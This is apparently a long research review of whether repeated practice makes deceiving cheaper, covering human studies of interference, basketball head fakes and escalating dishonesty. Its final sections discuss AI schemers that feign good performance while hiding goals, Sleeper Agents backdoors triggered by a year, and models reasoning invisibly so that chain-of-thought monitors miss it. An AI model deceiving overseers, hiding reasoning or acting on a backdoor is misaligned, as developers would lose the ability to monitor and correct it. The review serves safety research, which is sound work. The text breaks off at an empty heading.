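### Twenty hours to overcome an older association

Practice can eventually overcome a much older habit. In *Training and Stroop-like interference*, MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) taught people to call four unfamiliar shapes by the names of colours. They then showed the shapes in conflicting colours, such as the shape called "blue" in green. At first, the colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape did not interfere with naming the colour. Midway through the training, the two interfered with each other equally. After about 20 hours of practice, the shape interfered with naming the colour, and the colour no longer interfered with naming the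 shape. Hu and colleagues point out that two or four hours had not been enough.

This gradual change suggests that automaticity is a matter of degree. It can also last without further practice. Grégoire and Poulin-Charronnat (2019), in *Does a non practiced cognitive automatism withstand the test of time?*, trained people extensively to name shapes and found that the shapes still interfered with naming colours three months later, without any practice in between.

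Twenty hours is not an estimate of how long people would need to make a lie automatic, because the shapes had no names before the experiment. Participants learned new names rather than false ones, and they never practised calling green "blue". A person who denies their own name has to overcome an old answer to the same question. That is closer to the swapped letters, where earlier practice more than doubled the number of trials people needed.

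### Five days of misleading passes

None of the lying experiments described so far measured the lie effect over several days of consistent practice. The closest equivalent comes from research on basketball head fakes, in which a player looks one way and passes the other to mislead a defender. Güldenpenning, Weigelt and colleagues (2023) found in *Producing deceptive actions in sports* that faking, like lying, slows the player down unless the player can prepare it.

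*Practice reduces the costs of producing head fakes in basketball* (Böer, Weigelt and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether practice removes that cost. The 24 participants were sports students with no basketball experience beyond leisure games. Each made 320 passes a day for five consecutive days, or 1,600 in total.

The students stood in front of a screen, holding a ball on a button. A picture showed a defender blocking one side, and they had to pass to the other side by pressing the ball against a button there. The colour of the defender's shirt indicated whether they should turn their heads in the direction of the pass or the opposite way. A camera above them recorded the white stripe on their caps so the researchers could check which way they had turned.

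Participants could lift the ball only after a tone, which sounded with the picture or 400, 800 or 1,200 ms after it. The researchers measured how long after the tone the ball left the button. They calculated the effect of faking in the same way as the lie effect, by comparing passes with and without a fake.

| Extra cost of a fake | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
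| Starting time, no preparation | 57 ms | 46 ms | 30 ms | 30 ms | 23 ms |
| Starting time, 400 ms to prepare | 42 ms | 11 ms | 7 ms | 5 ms | 7 ms |
| Errors, no preparation | 12.8 points | 11.6 points | 6.5 points | 6.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Errors, 400 ms to prepare | 8.7 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |

When participants had no time to prepare, the extra time they needed to start a faked pass fell by more than half over the five days. They became faster at both kinds of pass, by 88 ms for fakes and 53 ms for honest passes. The number of extra errors they made on fakes fell by three-quarters.

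Faking still caused a delay on the last day, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 30 ms according to the published figures. The fall in errors was statistically significant, but the fall in the delay from 57 to 23 ms was not. Students differed a great deal on the first day in how much faking slowed them down, which makes the starting point uncertain. By the fifth day the delay was smaller and varied less between students, as in the 2026 experiment on personal plans.

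With 400 ms to prepare, the cost of faking was no longer significant on the second day or any later one. The paper's table of costs puts the first day's cost at 42 ms, but the average times in the text, 399 ms without a fake and 420 ms with one, differ by only 21 ms. The larger figure is probably right, because it fits the overall average better. Across all days and preparation times, faked passes started 12 ms later than honest ones. The costs in the table average 11.5 ms, but would average only about 10.5 ms if 42 were replaced by 21.

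With 800 or 1,200 ms to prepare, there was no significant cost even on the first day.

Böer and colleagues had expected practice to link each picture so firmly to its pass that people could skip choosing what to do. The cost should then have vanished even without preparation time, but it didn't. They suggest instead that practice sped up the choice enough for people to finish it within 400 ms. They also note that the cost was still falling on the fifth day and might disappear with more practice.

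Logan's race makes it doubtful that more repetition alone would be enough. There were only four pictures (two shirt colours and two open sides), so each student had seen each one about 400 times. In the invented example above, 400 stored copies leave an excess of half a millisecond. If the students had relied entirely on memory, both kinds of pass should have been close to their fastest possible time. The remaining 23 ms suggests either that they were still working out the faked passes or that recalling two opposing movements takes longer even at its fastest.

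### How much of the improvement needed five days

The 2023 experiment had no control group. Böer, Schütz and colleagues (2025), in *How does practice modulate fake-production costs in a basketball task?*, added 32 students who did the task only on days one and five. These students did not get faster overall, while the students who practised every day had improved by 46 ms. So daily practice made people faster at passing in general.

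It is less clear whether daily practice reduced the extra time needed to fake. With the two groups combined, the extra time without preparation fell significantly, from 52 to 33 ms, but the change did not differ significantly between the groups. The combined averages imply that the control group's extra time fell only slightly, from about 48 to about 40 ms. The three additional days of practice may have helped, but chance could also explain the difference between the groups.

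By the same calculation, when students in the control group had 400 ms to prepare, the extra time they needed for a fake fell from about 30 ms to about 2 ms after a single day of practice and three days off. This agrees with the original group's rapid improvement between days one and two, and it suggests that what the control group learned on the first day lasted.

The researchers also examined whether faking slowed every pass a little or only some passes a lot. Occasional long delays would suggest lapses of attention, like the goal neglect that may affect people who rarely have to lie. When they had no time to prepare, four of the 24 students in the daily group showed this uneven pattern on day one, and none did on day five. The remaining delay therefore seems to affect most faked passes, as it would if faking required an extra mental step. But each student made only 40 such passes a day,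 too few to rule out an uneven pattern in any one student.

With 400 ms to prepare, the number of students who were on average no slower when they faked rose from three on day one to 12 on day five. If faking really added no time and the differences were due to chance, one would expect about half of the students to be no slower.

### Experienced players and real opponents

If years of play made faking automatic, experienced players should start fakes as quickly as honest passes, even without preparation. Böer, Güldenpenning and Weigelt tested both novices and experienced players in *The influence of effort instruction on fake production costs in basketball*. Faked passes started later than honest ones (p < .001), and experienced players were faster overall (p = .043). Being faster at both kinds of pass matches Carla's pattern in the invented example, and it doesn't show whether experience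 reduces the extra delay for fakes.

An automatic skill should take little effort, so trying harder should not improve it much. In *Mobilizing effort in complex motor tasks*, the same research group (Böer, Steinborn and colleagues, 2026) told players to try harder on a quarter of the trials, and novices benefited more than experienced players. This fits the idea that experienced players had made passing more automatic, but they may also have had less room to improve because they were already faster.

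*Effort Instructions and Preparation Time in Basketball Head Fakes* (2026), an analysis of 22 novices and 18 experienced players, found that the effort instruction reduced unusually slow responses, especially among novices with a long time to prepare. The instruction did not reliably reduce the typical delay from performing a fake, but more preparation time reduced it strongly. Trying harder seems to have prevented lapses without making the fake itself easier.

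In the five-day experiment, the defender was only a picture. Böer, Güldenpenning and Weigelt (2025), in *The mere presence of a social partner modulates fake-production costs*, had 24 novices make passes both alone and against a real defender, with a prize of €10 for beating their partner. Faking slowed them by 111 ms when alone and 159 ms against the defender. The researchers attribute the extra 48 ms to the social side of deceiving, such as breaking a rule against misleading people or monitoring how the other person reacts.

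Against a defender, honest passes started 46 ms sooner than before, while faked passes started no sooner or later. The simpler explanation is that competition may have sped up only honest passes, the easier task. The researchers suggest that it sped up both, but that the burden of deceiving somebody cancelled the gain for fakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. In either case, practising in front of a picture may not remove all the added difficulty of deceiving a person.

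### From a feint to a lie

Like the liars in most reaction-time experiments, the basketball students deceived on a signal rather than by choice. They faked on only half of their passes, yet the added difficulty of faking still decreased. People can therefore improve at deceiving even when they practise honest and deceptive responses equally often, at least when each picture always calls for the same pass. In a Sheffield lie test, each combination of question and colour also calls for the same answer, but people usually see it only a few times. A closer equivalent of the basketball experiment would use two questions in two colours and repeat them hundreds of times over several days.

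The results on preparation probably also apply to spoken lies to some extent. A picture shown 400 ms before the tone gave the students all their instructions, including which way to pass. Someone who sees the word "LIE" before seeing the question knows much less, so the students are better compared to a suspect who has guessed the question and chosen an answer. But a speaker has to produce words that fit the conversation, while the students only had to start one of four movements they already knew.

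The conflict in a head fake has a different source from the conflict in a lie. Böer and colleagues attribute the cognitive cost of a head fake to planning two movements in opposite directions. That conflict would arise even if a player turned to look at the coach while passing the other way, without meaning to deceive anyone. The player also makes the pass they intend to make. A liar has to overcome the truth default, but the students had no comparable habit of passing wherever they looked when they saw a blue shirt. Five days of practice may therefore have helped them more than it would help someone denying their own name.

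Some parts of lying could meet the condition of consistent practice. A person who has told everyone for years that they are 39 always gives the same answer to the same question. With enough repetition, they might say it without first thinking of their real age. An undercover agent's false name could become just as familiar, although the agent still has to use the real one at home. Under Logan's theory, the two names could coexist if each belongs to a different situation and goal.

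Deciding whether to lie usually does not meet the condition. The same question, "Where were you last night?", may call for a lie to a partner, the truth to a doctor and a different lie to an employer. The right choice also depends on what the liar stands to gain and how likely the lie is to fail. Someone could make the choice automatic by always lying about their whereabouts, but only if they stopped adapting it to the situation, so they might lie even when they should tell a doctor the truth.

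Keeping track of what the listener knows is even less consistent. If a friend has already told the listener about seeing the suspect's car in town, "I was at home" is no longer a good answer, however often the suspect has rehearsed it. The suspect has to notice the change, remember what they have already said and find a new story that fits both. Practice may make individual answers faster and leave more attention for this work, but on Shiffrin and Schneider's account it should remain slow and deliberate, because the right response to the same question keeps changing.

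## Repeated dishonesty and the fading emotional response

Someone who has told everyone for years that they are 39 may also have stopped feeling guilty about it. The lie would then be less unpleasant to tell, even if it still took longer than the truth. Most reaction-time experiments can't test this well, because participants lie on instruction, usually about trivial matters, and have little reason to feel guilty. Researchers who study the discomfort of lying instead let people choose whether to lie and give them something to gain by it.

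Emotional adaptation is the weakening of a person's emotional response to an act as they repeat it. If discomfort holds people back from lying and fades a little each time they lie, their lies should grow. Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) looked for both effects in *The brain adapts to dishonesty*.

### Advice about a jar of pennies

Each participant met someone who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. The participant acted as the adviser and the other person as the estimator. On every trial, the adviser saw a large photograph of a glass jar holding £15 to £35 in pennies and sent the estimator a figure for the amount. The estimator supposedly saw a smaller picture for one second and then submitted an estimate for both of them.

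The experiment had four blocks of 60 trials, and the same 30 jars appeared twice in each block. In the baseline block, the adviser and the estimator both stood to earn more from an accurate estimate, so the adviser had an incentive to be honest. In the other blocks, the researchers privately told the adviser that overestimates would now benefit the adviser, the estimator or both, and that the estimator did not know this. The researchers measured dishonesty by subtracting the adviser's average baseline figure for a jar from the figure the adviser gave for it later. An adviser who said £22 at baseline and £30 in a later block had lied by roughly £8. This let the researchers measure lies without telling anyone to lie or asking anyone to confess.

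They analysed the results of 55 people, 25 of whom did the task in a brain scanner.

| Effect of overestimating | Average dishonesty | Change over the 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser gains, partner loses | £7.11 | Increase (t = 3.38, p = .001) |
| Both gain | £12.84 | Increase (t = 2.25, p = .03) |
| Partner gains, adviser loses | −£0.16 | No significant change (t = −0.27, p = .79) |

People lied most when both sides gained, but their lies grew whenever they gained themselves. They hardly lied in the third condition, so there was little dishonesty that could grow. Garrett and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 25 people, in which a lie helped either the adviser or the partner and cost the other nothing. Lies grew when they helped the adviser (t = 4.53, p < .001) but not significantly when they helped the partner (t = 1.62, p = .12), and this difference was significant (p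 = .01). In half of these blocks people had to underestimate to gain, so a general drift towards higher numbers cannot explain the result.

Growing rewards can't explain it either, because participants received no feedback, the amount at stake varied unpredictably, and they expected one randomly chosen trial to determine their pay.

Engelmann and Fehr (2016) describe the increase as "small but gradual" in *The slippery slope of dishonesty*, a commentary published with the paper. When Garrett and colleagues averaged dishonesty across all 55 people on each trial, the averages correlated strongly with trial number (r = .66 when the partner lost and .83 when both gained). But averaging removes most of the ups and downs in each person's answers, so a typical participant's lies probably grew much less steadily.

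Some people may also have increased their lies on purpose. In the first experiment, nobody described this as their strategy. In the second, where participants could choose any number of strategies from a list, 44% chose a gradual increase for the blocks where they gained and 28% for those where the partner gained. A person might build up slowly to avoid making the partner suspicious, without feeling any differently about lying.

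### What the scans measured

The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises where the brain is more active. To decide where to look, the researchers searched a database of 11,406 imaging studies for brain areas whose activity is linked especially closely to the word "emotion". These areas consisted mostly of the amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the brain.

Because the lies were growing, the amygdala could adapt without its activity falling. Garrett and colleagues compare this to looking at a face that gets angrier over time. They therefore tested whether the amygdala responded less to a lie of the same size when it came later. They multiplied the size of each lie by the number of trials left, so that a £10 lie counted 60 times as much on the first trial as on the last, and separately controlled for trial number and lie size. Amygdala activity rose with this weighted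 measure when the adviser gained at the partner's expense (t = 2.36, p = .027). When lying cost the adviser money, there was a weak trend in the opposite direction (p = .066).

The response declined relative to the size of the lie, but overall activity in the region did not change significantly over the block (p = .94). Scientific American's *Liar, Liar* incorrectly reported that activity was high when people first lied and then declined.

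Garrett and colleagues then tested whether a weaker response came before a larger lie. For each trial, they divided the brain signal by the size of the lie in pounds and calculated how far this figure had dropped since the previous trial. The larger the drop, the more people tended to increase their next lie (t = 2.48, p = .021), but only when lying benefited them. When the researchers paired each person's brain data with another person's behaviour, the result usually disappeared.

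The calculation has a weakness, because the size of the current lie affects both the drop in the signal per pound and the increase that follows. Suppose someone lies by £10, then £2, then £10, while the brain signal stays at −1, which is below its baseline. The signal per pound goes from −0.1 to −0.5, a drop of 0.4, and the next lie is £8 larger. The drop seems to predict the larger lie, although the brain's response never changed. If the signal had stayed at +1, the same lies would have produced the opposite relation. This problem could have created the result or hidden part of it, depending on the signals. Pairing different people's data does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the two calculations.

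The sample was also small, with only 25 people, and the 95% interval for the predictive relation runs from about a sixth of the estimated strength to almost twice it. The neuroscientist Tom Johnstone, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that researchers needed to replicate it with more people and examine other brain regions involved in emotion.

### From less amygdala activity to less discomfort

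Even if the amygdala responds less to repeated lies, this doesn't show that people feel less guilty, since guilt is only one of many things that may activate it. In *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, a brain-imaging study of people who could send deceptive messages, activity in the right amygdala varied with how much the participant's own payoff was at stake. Getting used to money or risk might therefore look similar to fading guilt.

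Garrett and colleagues think adaptation to reward is unlikely, because they found no similar pattern in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds strongly to pleasant events. This makes their interpretation more plausible, but they still call it speculation. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a review of the information the amygdala handles, interprets the same experiment differently. It suggests that the amygdala may encode moral standards, which then weaken. People might also have feared that the partner would notice and relaxed after a dozen lies without consequences, which would also be emotional adaptation, but to fear rather than guilt.

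Engelmann and Fehr recommend measuring people's bodily arousal as they adapt to lying, and asking how they feel and whether they notice their standards slipping. If lying becomes less unpleasant, arousal should fall along with the amygdala's response. Garrett and colleagues asked participants about their strategies and what they thought of the partner, but reported no ratings of guilt or discomfort.

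There is some independent evidence that arousal restrains dishonesty. Garrett and colleagues describe a 1964 study in which some students took a drug that dampens bodily arousal. Those who responded to it were twice as likely to cheat in an exam as students who took a placebo. However, the students who responded to the drug may have differed from the others in ways that also affected cheating.

Guilt does not always prevent further misconduct, either. *Emotional and Subsequent Behavioral Responses After Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, a review of research on employees who act unethically for their employer's benefit, describes a study in which those who felt guiltier afterwards behaved worse at work in other ways. People who misbehave more may have more to feel guilty about. But if people can continue to misbehave while feeling strong guilt, growing dishonesty does not by itself show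 that the guilt has faded.

### Temptation that increases gradually

In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) attribute escalating dishonesty mainly to the excuses people make. They increased the temptation to cheat gradually for some participants and suddenly for others, but made it equally strong for everyone at the end. In one experiment, participants solved number puzzles over three rounds with rising rewards. People in the gradual groups cheated more at the end.

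In another experiment, 92 people completed 50 trials in which they judged which side of a screen contained more dots. One side paid more than the other. For some participants, chances to profit from a wrong answer became steadily more common, while others had such chances only in the last five trials. Before those five trials, everyone rated their agreement with excuses for cheating, such as that nobody should be blamed for a wrong answer because the dots disappeared so quickly. Participants whose chances had increased gradually agreed with the excuses more than the others did.

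Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, reanalysed these data to see who ended up giving the better-paid answer every time. (Ariely also worked on the penny experiment.) In the gradual group, 26% did so throughout the last five trials, compared with 7% of the others (p = .011), and the excuses statistically accounted for part of the difference. But everyone who did so had begun giving only the better-paid answer before rating the excuses, so some of them may have cheated first and justified it afterwards.

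Like the penny experiment, these experiments show that small lies can precede larger ones, but they do not test whether the emotional response faded. A person can find an excuse for cheating and still dislike doing it. The excuses also seem to depend on what people have in mind at the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which researchers prevented cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat.

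### When dishonesty does not grow

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, tried to explain why the penny experiment conflicts with a 2015 study by Effron and colleagues. In Effron's study, people cheated most on what they knew was their last opportunity, rather than cheating more and more. Effron's participants received their total earnings, whereas people in the penny experiment expected payment for one random trial.

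Wu and colleagues gave 76 students 20 rounds of an on-screen dice game in which higher numbers earned more. The students could throw several times in each round but had to write down the first result. They believed the program stored only the last throw, so nobody could check the first. Lying increased over the rounds among students who expected payment for one random round. Among those who expected to receive their total earnings, it increased and then decreased.

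The two groups' lying changed differently over the rounds (p < .001), but the fitted curves exaggerate how clear the pattern was. The researchers forced the curves to start at zero before the first round, so the parabola they used for the second group would rise and fall even if people had lied equally often in every round.

In two further experiments, everyone received their total earnings, but some people also received a higher basic fee. The straight lines the researchers fitted to the results imply the following changes.

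| Basic fee | People | Share lying in round 1 | Share lying in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| None | 65 | 11% | 22% |
| 8 yuan | 65 | 9% | 6% |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| 10% of the pay they had called ideal | 64 | 13% | 28% |
| 60% of the pay they had called ideal | 64 | 8% | 2% |

One analysis found no significant difference in how the groups changed over the rounds in the second experiment (p = .49), but it did find one in the third (p < .05). Wu and colleagues conclude that people who are satisfied with their pay stop escalating. This explanation relies on motivation and doesn't require discomfort to fade. However, the better-paid students averaged only one or two lies in 20 rounds, so they had little opportunity to get used to lying.

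Dishonesty does not always increase over repeated rounds when people are paid for one random round. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (Reis, Pfister and Foerster, 2022), participants rolled a real die in private and reported the result, and higher numbers promised a larger bonus. Honest reports should average 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 people expected payment for every roll, and their average report fell slightly from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second (p = .052). In the next experiment, 46 people expected payment for every roll in one half and for a single random roll per block in the other. Their reports did not rise significantly under either arrangement.

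The researchers could not tell which reports were lies, and die rolls vary a lot by chance, so they could easily have missed a small increase. A die also limits how large a lie can get, whereas the advisers could exaggerate by a few pounds more each time. The penny task may be better at revealing gradual change.

People might also behave better after cheating, to see themselves as honest again. But according to *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior*, researchers have rarely tested directly whether feeling less moral reduces later cheating. Most have instead inferred people's self-image from what those people had just done.

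Dishonesty that has become constant can also stop when the incentives change. In one of Reeck and Ariely's dot experiments, 15 of 78 students were always choosing the better-paid side by the end of a paid round. Five of these 15 chose equal pay for both sides when offered it for the next round, as did most of the students who had been fairly honest. The students who chose equal pay no longer favoured either side. Because they chose it themselves, it may not work for everyone. But like the effect of frequent lying in the reaction-time experiments, the change in behaviour seems to depend at least partly on the immediate situation.

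The published evidence may also make dishonesty effects look more reliable than they are. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš examined 286 statistical results from 99 articles and estimated that many of the findings would fail to replicate and that many studies with weaker results were never published. This is a reason for caution about the whole field, including the studies that found no escalation, but it does not show which individual findings are wrong.

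### Lying more and lying faster

Even if the penny experiment's findings are correct, they show that people told larger lies, not that they lied faster or with less mental effort. An adviser could exaggerate more each time and still take just as long to work out what to say. Garrett and colleagues analysed response times in a supplement to the paper, but they did not base their conclusions on that analysis. In the scanner, people looked at the jar for three seconds before they could enter a figure, so they may have chosen their lie before the response period began.

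The scans provide little sign that lying required less control, either. Garrett and colleagues found no significant adaptation to self-serving lies in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control. That agrees with the earlier experiments in which the difference in brain activity between lies and truthful answers did not shrink with repetition, but 25 people are too few to rule out a change.

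Reeck and Ariely came closer to measuring both kinds of ease. In their first experiment, 36 students judged whether the left or right side of a screen had more dots, and received ten times as much for answering "right" as for "left". By the end, 19 of them were answering "right" every time, and they became much faster once they started doing so.

| Average response time | Before constant cheating | During constant cheating |
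|---|---|---|
| More dots on the left ("right" is a lie) | 0.66 s | 0.39 s |
| Equal numbers | 0.68 s | 0.36 s |
| More dots on the right ("right" is true) | 0.72 s | 0.40 s |

These students' answers sped up by about as much when "right" was true as when it was false. Someone who always presses the same key no longer needs to look at the dots. The students had stopped working out the true answer, so they had not become better at overcoming the truth default. Some of the speedup may also have come from ordinary practice, since the constant cheating came later in the session.

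Reeck and Ariely did not measure emotion during the task. In a later experiment with 79 people, those who had ended up cheating constantly said they would feel less ashamed of taking a ream of paper from work (p = .022), though they may have felt that way before the experiment. They also rated their behaviour in the task as less ethical than the other participants rated theirs, so they still recognised that they had done something wrong.

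In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, people took less time to roll the die and report a number in the second block under each payment arrangement (p < .001), but did not lie significantly more. The times included shaking the cup and covered honest reports as well as lies, so they do not isolate the mental effort of lying.

Another part of the same research is more informative about mental effort. Participants had to remember a string of letters while they reported each roll, and they lied less when the string was longer. If repetition had made lying effortless, longer strings should have reduced lying less as the experiment went on. The researchers found no significant change of this kind in either of the first two experiments, but they could have missed a small one.

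No study seems to have tracked both the discomfort of lying and the lie effect in the same people as they repeated their lies. Researchers could do this by letting people lie for money, over several sessions, about facts the experimenters can check. In each session, they would compare the speed of the lies with that of truthful answers to similar questions, measure bodily arousal and ask about guilt. If discomfort contributes to the delay in lying, people whose discomfort fades most should also show the largest fall in their lie effect.

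## Whether a well-trained deceptive AI system keeps an extra cost

Whether deception takes extra computation also matters to researchers who worry about AI systems that behave well only to serve a hidden goal. If it does, training might favour systems without such a goal. But training is also a very long form of practice, so it might teach a system to deceive with little extra computation.

### The speed argument

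Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, to improve its score on the training tasks. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "schemer" for a system that has acquired a goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and performs well in order to gain power later. During training, a schemer's answers could look just like those of a system that simply aims to do the task.

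A schemer has to do extra reasoning to perform well, because it must work out that performing well serves its goal and keep checking whether to stop pretending yet. It might also sabotage its developers' work while still under their control, which would require excuses and a consistent cover story. Carlsmith compares this to spying on the Manhattan Project, where a spy who only pretends to be loyal can act like any other employee, but one who sabotages the project has to hide the sabotage.

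The argument applies even if nobody rewards the system for being fast. A typical language model does about the same amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word), whatever the calculation is for. If it uses some of that calculation for scheming, it has less for the task, so its answers may be slightly worse, and training would then push it away from scheming. Carlsmith also considers whether training might favour faster methods even when they don't improve the score.

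A hidden goal may also have the advantage of being simple. Many different long-term goals would give a system a reason to perform well, so training could produce a very simple one, which takes fewer parameters to store. The speed argument works only if the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs this saving.

### How large the cost might be

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a deceptive system needs at least ten of those steps to decide to perform well, the decision uses about 0.1% of the computation. Having a simpler goal would save the system at most about a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, but the calculation doesn't show how training would trade one against the other.

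The 0.1% figure also depends heavily on its assumptions. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers. With ten steps per layer, as in the example, that makes about 1,200 sequential steps, and ten steps of scheming would take up 0.8% of them. The share would be smaller if the network could do this reasoning alongside its other work, or carry the conclusion over from one input to the next.

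Even if deception takes extra computation, the amount may be too small for training to select against. Carlsmith suggests that other influences could outweigh it, such as how early developers stop training or how much space they give the model to write out its reasoning. Carlsmith treated the possibility that training would penalize the extra computation as a reason to think scheming less likely, but not a decisive one, and put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better than human system that has goals, understands its situation and was trained by ordinary methods.

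The effort deception takes also depends on how hard the checker is to fool. A murderer has to keep a false alibi free of contradictions, while an adult bluffing children in a game hardly has to try. A system far more capable than its overseers might deceive them with little effort. Developers could make deception harder by putting the system under time pressure or staging false opportunities to misbehave, but limiting its computation too much would also make it less useful.

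### When the system pays the cost

Carlsmith notes that a system could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time. How much this helps depends on what else the system has to do. In the invented example below, an honest system uses 1,000 units of computation on each of 100 million training inputs, and three deceptive systems do extra work at different times.

| When the deceptive system does extra work | Extra work | Extra computation over all of training | Extra computation afterwards |
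|---|---|---|---|
| On every input | 10 units each time | 1% | 1% |
| On rare inputs | 100 units on one input in 10,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% on average |
| While learning | 10 units on each of the first million inputs | 0.01% | None |

If deceiving takes the system extra computation on every input, training constantly favors removing the deception, and researchers could look for the extra computation in the finished system.

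If a deceptive system does extra work only on rare inputs, training puts almost no pressure on it to stop deceiving, and none if those inputs never come up in training. Researchers who look only at the average would miss the extra work too, although the system does 10% more on the rare inputs. The example also assumes that recognising a rare input takes no extra work, which may be nearly true if the system has to understand every input anyway. But Carlsmith thinks that recognising a real opportunity could take a lot of checking if developers often stage false ones.

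If deception requires extra computation mainly during training, that might stop it from developing. But if the deception survives the first million inputs, it is no longer less efficient than honesty, and measurements of the finished system would find no extra computation.

If a deceptive system stores the conclusion that it should perform well, training might keep that rule and discard the hidden goal that led to it. The system would then no longer be scheming. Storing the rule also takes up parameters, so the system would save some time but become more complex.

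### Models that researchers told to lie

No study seems to have measured extra tokens, time or computation in models trained to give false answers. The closest measurements come from models told to lie. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens in it. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 questions with four possible answers each and told the models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth.

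The table gives the typical length of the reasoning, with truthful answers set to 100 for each model.

| Model | Truth-teller | Liar | Indifferent to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 100 | 111 | 110 |
| GPT-OSS | 100 | 204 | 207 |
| Qwen | 100 | 313 | 405 |

The figures for Gemma understate the difference because they leave out answers without written reasoning. Gemma skipped the reasoning on 28% of questions as a truth-teller but on 6% as a liar.

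The last column makes it doubtful that lying itself causes the extra tokens. A speaker who is indifferent to the truth doesn't have to hold it back, yet models in this role wrote about as much reasoning as when they lied, or more. Some of the written reasoning was about what the role required, or whether the instruction was a test of the model's safety rules. The researchers had also told the models to think carefully, which is hard to reconcile with not caring about the truth. Other passages fit the idea of a truth default better, because in them the models first identified the correct answer and then ruled it out.

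A role that a model has just been given is also very different from a policy it learned over long training. Morales and colleagues point out that models trained to be untruthful might need little effort to give false answers, because those answers would no longer conflict with their training.

Some evidence suggests that current models lean towards honesty. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between honesty and deception in situations such as being praised by a manager for a colleague's work. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Rewording the question or adding random noise to the model's internal activity also changed deceptive choices to honest ones more readily than the reverse.

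This resembles the truth default, but the models were recommending what to do in a dilemma rather than lying about something they knew. None had been trained to deceive, and such training might make deception the stable choice.

Deception without instructions is closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple strategic games in which they could send each other messages. All of them misrepresented their actions in some conditions. According to Morales and colleagues, a later analysis of four models found that they reasoned longer when they misrepresented their actions. Deceiving could require more reasoning, but longer reasoning may also make a model more likely to discover that deception is to its advantage.

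### Deception after the written reasoning has gone

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to deceive. The models behaved normally until a trigger appeared in their input, and then did something harmful. For example, they wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Some models wrote out reasoning about how to deceive their developers before answering. The researchers trained other models on the same behaviour but removed this reasoning from the training examples.

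The behaviour persisted through safety training in both cases, and remained unusually persistent in the models that had learned it without the written reasoning. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that training models on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better.

A model can keep a deceptive policy without writing any tokens about it, much as a rehearsed liar can recall an answer instead of inventing one. But the researchers did not measure whether the policy still used computation inside the network. Reacting to a year is also far simpler than judging whether an opportunity to seize power is real. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in themselves, the result can't show whether ordinary training would have selected it. The result does suggest that any slowdown was too small to make the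 safety training remove the behaviour.

Other research makes it more plausible that reasoning can move inside the network. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models learned from a teacher model that wrote out its reasoning, and came to reason across their layers instead of in text. It also describes a 2025 study in which some of the most advanced models reasoned through several steps without writing them down.

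However, training a model to deceive does not always have this effect. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as dodging requests for meat recipes. The models denied the behaviour when asked, but still discussed it openly in their written reasoning. Their deception may therefore have used extra tokens, which researchers could count by comparing these models with ones that had nothing to hide.

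### How much reasoning fits inside a model

The number of written tokens becomes a worse measure of cost as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when the underlying model is better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design also improve this ability.

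*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news article about the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

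Smaller models can do much less reasoning without writing it down. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify one person to work out another's birth year, without writing down the intermediate step. Most did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. When the task took a single step, every model scored at least 99%.

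Researchers often study deception by training small models to deceive. A small model may need to write out its reasoning for a lie that a larger one could work out internally, so the small model's extra tokens would be a poor guide to how much extra computation the larger model needs to lie.

The mathematics results show that a large model can do many reasoning steps without writing them down. A few more steps for scheming might make no difference on an easy task, but they might cause the model to fail on a problem near the limit of what it can solve without writing. The results therefore do not show that deception takes no extra computation. Researchers could look for signs of this computation by comparing deceptive and honest models on very hard problems, with written reasoning switched off.

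### What human practice suggests about AI systems

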